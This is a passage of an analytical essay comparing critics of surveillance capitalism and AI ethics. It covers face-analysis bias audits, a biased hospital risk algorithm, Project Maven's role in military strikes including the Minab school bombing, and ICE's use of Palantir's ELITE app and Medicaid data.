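The evidence suggests that targeted ads can shift a small number of people, which may matter in a very close race, but it does not show anything like control over behavior. Bosworth, whom Zuboff quotes praising the Trump campaign's use of Facebook, dismissed Cambridge Analytica in the same memo as a seller of snake oil. He had an interest in both judgments. But a campaign that marks millions of Black citizens as people who should stay home has wronged them even if the ads fail and every one of them votes.

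### Gender Shades and the limits of accuracy

Zuboff fears systems that reveal too much about people, but in 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, documented face-analysis systems that did not reliably classify Black women as women.

Their study, *Gender Shades*, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Roughly 80 percent or more of the faces in two existing test collections had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from pictures of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. They graded each person's skin on a scale dermatologists use and compared results for darker- and lighter-skinned women and men. IBM's product was right about 88 percent of the time overall but misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. None of the three products misclassified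 more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

These are error rates for guessing a person's gender, though people often cite them as error rates for face recognition, which identifies who someone is. The American standards agency NIST tested identification in 2019. Many of the 189 algorithms it examined were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people if they were Black or Asian than if they were White. Companies have since improved their products. Within about a year of the first gender test, Microsoft had cut its errors for darker-skinned women from 20.8 percent to 1.5 percent.

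The best identification systems now make few mistakes with clear photographs, but less accurate ones remain in use. In December 2025 the British government published a test of software that police used to search a national database of custody photographs. When testers searched for people who were not in the database, the software at one setting wrongly returned a match in 0.04 percent of searches for White people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 percent. A stricter setting reduced the gap, but police leaders had abandoned it after forces complained that it gave them fewer leads. The government said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias.

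Benjamin would still object to the replacement if it worked as promised. In *Race After Technology* she recalls that manufacturers calibrated color film on White subjects, so it reproduced dark skin badly. *Discriminatory data*, a review of the book in *Radical Philosophy*, describes how she compares this invisibility with the hypervisibility of dark-skinned people to surveillance cameras. A camera that photographs Black people well can still harm them. Polaroid's ID-2 camera had a button that boosted the flash, and South Africa's apartheid government used it to photograph Black people for the passbooks they had to carry. More recently, the landlord of a majority-Black apartment complex in Brooklyn tried to install face recognition. Arnett counts this among the first attempts to use the technology in New York City housing. The tenants didn't want a system tracking them at home, however accurate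 it was, and the landlord dropped the plan.

Crawford objects to the categories themselves. She argues in *Atlas of AI* that engineers treat gender and race as facts that software can read from a face, and then debate how often it reads them correctly. Equal error rates would not remove that assumption. One of her examples is a set of about a million faces that IBM released in 2019 to make face recognition fairer. IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people in them, which is the kind of extraction Zuboff condemns. IBM also described the faces partly by measuring the proportions of their heads, and Crawford connects this with the nineteenth-century scientists who measured skulls to rank races.

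Crawford and Zuboff disagree about emotion recognition. Zuboff quotes a 2019 announcement that Amazon's face-analysis software could now detect fear, and writes that the company secretly takes this knowledge from people. Crawford doubts that the software can detect emotions, because facial expressions are an unreliable guide to what people feel. She cites research in which such software rated Black faces as angrier than White ones, even after accounting for how much each person was smiling. If Crawford is right, the company attributes false feelings to a Black man rather than discovering his private ones, and an employer or a police officer may believe the result.

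Measuring errors is still useful. Campaigners who wanted to stop face recognition altogether made good use of the error rates. In June 2020, after two years of published audits and during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended sales of its system to the police.

### A hospital algorithm

Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for extra help, such as more time with nurses and easier appointments. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used product through the records of about 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital. The software did not use race. It estimated how much each patient's care would cost over the coming year, and the hospital automatically identified the top 3 percent for its extra-help program.

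Sick people generally use more care, so cost looked like a reasonable stand-in for need, but spending also depends on whether people can reach a doctor, whether they trust the doctor, and how the doctor treats them. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The software therefore predicted costs about equally well for both groups while underestimating how ill Black patients were. At the score that triggered extra help, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

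To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing relatively healthy White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. A practical replacement for the algorithm would probably raise that share less. When the researchers trained their own models, the highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black if the model predicted cost and 26.7 percent Black if it predicted chronic illness. They also worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84 percent.

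In a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Benjamin objected to the statement that Black patients "cost less", because it makes the spending gap sound like a fact about the patients. In her view, the health system values them less and spends accordingly. The case is a clear example of what she calls the New Jim Code, because a formula that ignored race turned past neglect into a reason to offer less help. Predicting illness instead of cost corrects the ranking but does not change how doctors and hospitals treat the patients.

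### One source of harm or several

Zuboff traces harms that specialists treat separately, such as disinformation and lost privacy, to the extraction of behavioral data. She does not apply this argument to research on algorithmic bias, but extending it there is a natural inference, since bias also has its own experts and remedies, such as audits and more balanced data. If the argument holds there, ending the extraction should remove most of the bias.

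Ending what Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism would not have repaired the hospital algorithm. That software relied on insurance claims, which hospitals and insurers would have kept even if nobody had invented behavioral advertising. Its scores do resemble Zuboff's "prediction products", because a company made forecasts from records of people's past care and sold them to other organizations. But patients who had freely agreed to every use of their records would have received the same scores, because the designers had chosen to predict medical costs instead of health needs. To find the error, Obermeyer's team had to compare the scores with more data, on patients' race, diagnoses and test results. A strict ban on reusing personal records could have kept the problem hidden.

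In face recognition, consent and accuracy are separate problems. A ban on gathering photographs of faces without permission would have stopped IBM's collection, but it would not have made anyone's software accurate, because a company can build a biased system entirely from photographs of willing volunteers. An accurate system can also scan everyone who walks past a camera without asking them.

Zuboff's argument works best for the 2016 campaign. Without detailed profiles and ads that only their targets could see, a campaign would have found it much harder to secretly discourage selected Black voters from voting. But voter suppression is older than targeted ads. Kim and colleagues trace it back to the years after the Civil War, and its later forms included flyers giving false information about when and where to vote. Ending the trade in behavioral data would remove an efficient way of finding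 those voters, but people who want to keep them from the polls could still use older methods such as flyers.

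## The role of the state: Project Maven and immigration enforcement

Only a government can outlaw the trade in behavioral data, so Zuboff's remedy depends on the state. She also holds the state partly responsible for the trade. In 2000, most members of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, concluded that internet companies could not be left to protect privacy on their own, and they proposed a federal law. Zuboff quotes Peter Swire, formerly the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, as saying that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress "lost interest in regulating information usage in the private sector".

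Intelligence agencies now wanted as much data as they could get. The Constitution limited what they could collect themselves but gave little protection to data that companies already held, so officials had a reason to let the companies keep collecting. Zuboff calls this unwritten policy "surveillance exceptionalism", the habit of exempting surveillance from ordinary legal limits on security grounds. In March 2013 the CIA's chief technology officer told a technology conference that the agency tried to "collect everything and hang on to it forever", and he praised Google and Facebook as sources. Within months Edward Snowden, who had been in the audience, gave journalists documents about PRISM, a program through which the National Security Agency obtained data from nine companies.

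The attacks may not have been decisive. Congress had not passed the privacy law before them and still hadn't when Zuboff wrote two decades later, long after the panic had faded. She attributes the delay partly to both parties' faith in free markets and partly to lobbying.

Zuboff sees the same bargain in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 to advise on military AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its members included senior people from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It met in secret until a freedom-of-information lawsuit forced it to open its records. In its interim report of November 2019, the commission argued that the reason for haste was now competition from China instead of terrorism. It warned that "the government depends on the commercial sector", while AI companies did not need the government's business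 and often saw its rules as a nuisance. Zuboff reads this as a threat that the companies will withhold their talent and money from any state that tries to restrain them.

She overstates the case in two places. She counts 11 technology executives among the 13 members who served under Schmidt and his vice chairman, Robert Work, but the 13 included a university president, a former communications regulator and a NASA scientist. She also writes that the commission demanded freedom from any law, but the passage she quotes only credits low regulation with helping American start-ups. Still, Congress had asked technology leaders how much the country needed their companies, and it gave no seat to a civil liberties or labor advocate.

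Zuboff's worst case is the fusion scenario, in which corporate and government surveillance merge. In her December 2025 interview with *El País*, she described Donald Trump and the technology leaders as partners in a "marriage" that leads toward it. The word implies that the state and the technology companies were once separate, which the AI ethics critics doubt.

### Force as part of the purpose

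Crawford also draws on Snowden's documents in the chapter of *Atlas of AI* on the state. She argues that military and intelligence agencies shaped AI by paying for much of it, and that their methods of finding targets have since spread to police forces, immigration agencies and welfare offices, often through private contractors. One of her examples is the "signature strike", in which American forces killed unidentified people because their phone records and movements resembled a militant's. Closer supervision might have reduced mistakes, but the program's purpose would still have been to choose people to kill.

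Benjamin writes about policing and prisons. In *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice*, the last chapter of *Race After Technology*, she compares two apps for people who cannot afford bail. Appolition turns users' spare change into bail money, and had raised $230,000 and freed more than 65 people by the time she wrote. Promise, a start-up backed by the rapper Jay-Z, tracks released defendants by app and GPS. It can charge a county $17 where a day in jail may cost $200. Benjamin accepts that this is arguably better than a cell, but objects that Promise makes it easier to send people back for technical violations and extends the prison into their daily lives. Zuboff would want to know what the company does with the location data, while Benjamin would object even if the company deleted it every night.

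Gebru took a similar position in a June 2020 interview with *The New York Times*, while she still worked at Google, saying that police use of face recognition "should be banned at the moment". She cited the errors she had helped to measure, but added that the police could misuse even a perfect system. In Baltimore, they had used the technology to identify people protesting the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in police custody. She has also argued that military funders and companies seeking profit have steered AI research since its beginnings, and her own institute, DAIR, started with money from foundations instead.

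### From Google to Palantir

Robert Work also started Project Maven in 2017, when he was deputy defense secretary. Its first task was to build software that could pick out people and vehicles in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google worked on the software. *The Intercept* reported in 2019 that some of the online workers who labeled images for the project earned as little as a dollar an hour and did not know what the labels were for.

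Google's employees found out about the Project Maven contract in early 2018. More than 3,000 signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but removed that commitment in February 2025.

Schmidt's commission worried about companies that can walk away from the Pentagon, and Zuboff describes companies of that kind. Palantir, which became Maven's main contractor, is different. It had early backing from the CIA's venture capital arm and has long earned more than half its revenue from governments. It mostly sells software for combining data that its customers already hold, so it doesn't need a search engine or a social network to gather behavioral surplus. In 2024 it won a five-year contract that extended Maven to thousands of users at five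 military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in *Foreign Policy In Focus*, cites Reuters as reporting that the Pentagon gave Maven permanent status in March 2026 and that the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes on Iran.

Zuboff's theory explains why the military came to need Silicon Valley. It says much less about bombing, because instrumentarian power works without force.

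Maven's early record is hard to judge because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes one strike that did. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, as it was designed to do, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the three men inside were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The military rejected his claim.

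Shabibi also used records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, to compare the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the findings, reports that alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153. The minimum count of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, or from about four deaths per ten strikes to about five. Shortly before Maven arrived, however, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where looser rules applied. The figures can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the rules, but they don't support the claim that AI made the strikes safer for civilians.

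### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Strikes that day hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other reports give slightly different numbers.

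Press reports citing American officials say the United States carried out the strike, and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarizes it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that overstates AI's role, since the review, as Erfan describes it, also blamed old satellite images and staffing cuts. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the military had not properly updated its record of the site after it changed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, *Outlook India* reported in September. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so outsiders cannot check how the school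 became a target or how long anyone spent reviewing it.

Palantir and the press could both be right. If the military's record still listed the site as a target, software that passed the listing along was working as designed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

The Pentagon had recently cut many of the staff who worked to protect civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the department launched a program in 2022 to map where civilians were before an attack and study the risks to them, then dismantled it in 2025. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had made "lethality" his priority. The department also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to *Hegseth's War Department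 Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

This looks more like Crawford's account than a failure of oversight, because the government deliberately removed the oversight. But Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, found that Hegseth had polled his top commanders before he made the cuts and that all of them wanted to keep the civilian protection program. By August the department was considering partly restoring it. Anyone who treats violence against civilians as the purpose of military technology has to explain why the commanders defended a program to limit it.

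### ELITE and the Woodburn raid

Palantir also builds software for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants. In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed an app that shows agents a map of people they might deport. Agents can open a dossier on each person, with a score for how likely the address is to be current. The score rates only the address, so someone with a score of 100 may be in the country legally. According to Particle News, the user guide shows that agents can also select many people at once by drawing a shape on the map. Procurement records link the app to a Palantir contract worth about $30 million.

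Much of the data comes from the government. The user guide lists records from the health department and the immigration service, along with a source called CLEAR, which may be a database that Thomson Reuters sells. The health records include addresses from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. More than 20 states sued to stop ICE from using them. In December 2025, federal judge Vince Chhabria allowed the health agency to share basic details, such as addresses, about immigrants without lawful status.

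The health agency went further. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes a file that the agency sent to ICE on January 7, with data on millions of people, including some in the country legally. ICE passed the data to Palantir. The judge paused the sharing in May, but the agency then mistakenly sent ICE the same file again. ICE said it deleted that copy without using it for enforcement, then found that half a dozen of its staff still had the January version. It could not promise that there were no other copies. When the states asked how officials had made sure Palantir deleted its copy, they learned that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and later deleted it from the chat.

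The best-documented raid involving ELITE took place earlier, on October 30, 2025, in Woodburn, Oregon, a mostly Latino farming town. ICE officers waited outside an apartment complex after the app flagged the neighborhood, IBTimes UK reported. They smashed the window of a van carrying a woman to work, pulled her out and scanned her face with another app, which returned two different names. They arrested more than 30 people that day. Lawyers could reach only five of them, and all five were released after courts found their detentions unlawful, according to OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025). No published evidence shows that Medicaid records led the officers to Woodburn, and the January file did not yet exist.

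Biometric Update reported an official's testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". The judge in the Oregon case, Mustafa Kasubhai, found that officers went to the town "because of the large number of agricultural workers living in those areas", according to Techdirt's *Oregon Federal Judge Says ICE’s Warrantless Arrests Are Illegal*. Better leads would not have changed how ICE chose the town. Benjamin's work would lead a reader to expect this, since the agency decides which groups to search for even if a score from 0 to 100 looks neutral.

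ELITE also resembles Zuboff's fusion scenario, but in PRISM data went from companies to the government, whereas here the government collected most of the known data and gave some of it to a company. Her term "behavioral surplus" does not fit an address that a patient gave to get insurance, but her underlying complaint still applies because the patient never agreed to this use.

### Two kinds of abolition

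Zuboff and Benjamin both call for abolition. Zuboff wants democracies to outlaw the secret taking of behavioral data, because she thinks regulation can only moderate a practice that should not exist. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* she compares the sale of predictions about people to markets in human organs and slaves, which democracies have banned. Her form of abolition would keep the state and give it more laws to enforce.

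Benjamin takes the word "abolition" from the movements against slavery and prisons and applies it to state institutions as well. In *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice* she traces it to Latin roots meaning "destroy" and "grow". Abolitionists want to close prisons and also provide the schools, health care and jobs that would make them unnecessary. She warns that moving money from prisons to public services is not enough, because schools and public housing can themselves work as extensions of the prison system. The Medicaid case shows that health insurance can become an extension of the deportation system.

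Zuboff's law would deprive ELITE of commercial data that companies had gathered in secret. It would also end what she calls "data laundering", in which agencies buy location records that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. But it would not remove the Medicaid addresses, because a public agency collected them openly. Protecting those requires a law against the government's reuse of its own records. Benjamin's abolition deals with the arrests directly, but it would take far longer and need much wider public support, and in the meantime Appolition still has to pay money to the courts it opposes.

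Crawford and Gebru propose more limited steps. Crawford defends refusing some systems outright. The AI Now Institute, which she co-founded, called in 2019 for a halt to face recognition in sensitive settings and a ban on emotion recognition in important decisions. The institute has also sought legal protection for technology workers who object to what they are building, as Google employees did. Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors wrote in 2023 that governments should make companies disclose their training data and show that their products are safe. She also wants public money for research institutes independent of the large companies.

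### Whether to trust the state

The main objection to Zuboff's remedy comes from Zuboff's account of the past. She writes that every liberal democracy, to varying degrees, chose surveillance capitalism over its own principles because its security services wanted the data. Those governments have the same interest now. She partly excuses the public because the arrangement was secret, but everyone has been able to read about PRISM since 2013.

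Zuboff replies that only democracies can do the job, because only they have both the legitimate authority to make law and the power to enforce it. Customers can't opt out, and companies won't stop while the practice is profitable. She calls democracy "the old, slow and messy incumbent", and she puts particular hope in the European Union, whose data protection laws she says lead the world.

The European record partly supports her. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, which is close to what Crawford wanted. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European equivalent of Project Maven. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening data protection rules for companies that train AI.

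Critics who distrust the state still need it to carry out their proposals. Google employees pressured the company to leave Project Maven, but the Pentagon found another contractor. A refusal, unlike a law, binds only the people who refuse. Crawford's bans and Gebru's disclosure rules therefore need a government willing to enforce them, and in Palantir's case that government is also a major customer. Benjamin's program needs legislatures to cut police budgets.

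The limits on ICE so far have come from some parts of the American state acting against others, though both sides tend to write about the state as if it acted as one. State governments brought the Medicaid case, and a federal judge paused the data sharing. In Oregon, Judge Kasubhai ordered immigration agents in February 2026 to stop arresting people without warrants unless they were likely to escape (Rush, 2026, *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there’s a risk*). That order came three months after the Woodburn raid, and lawyers had never reached most of the people arrested there.
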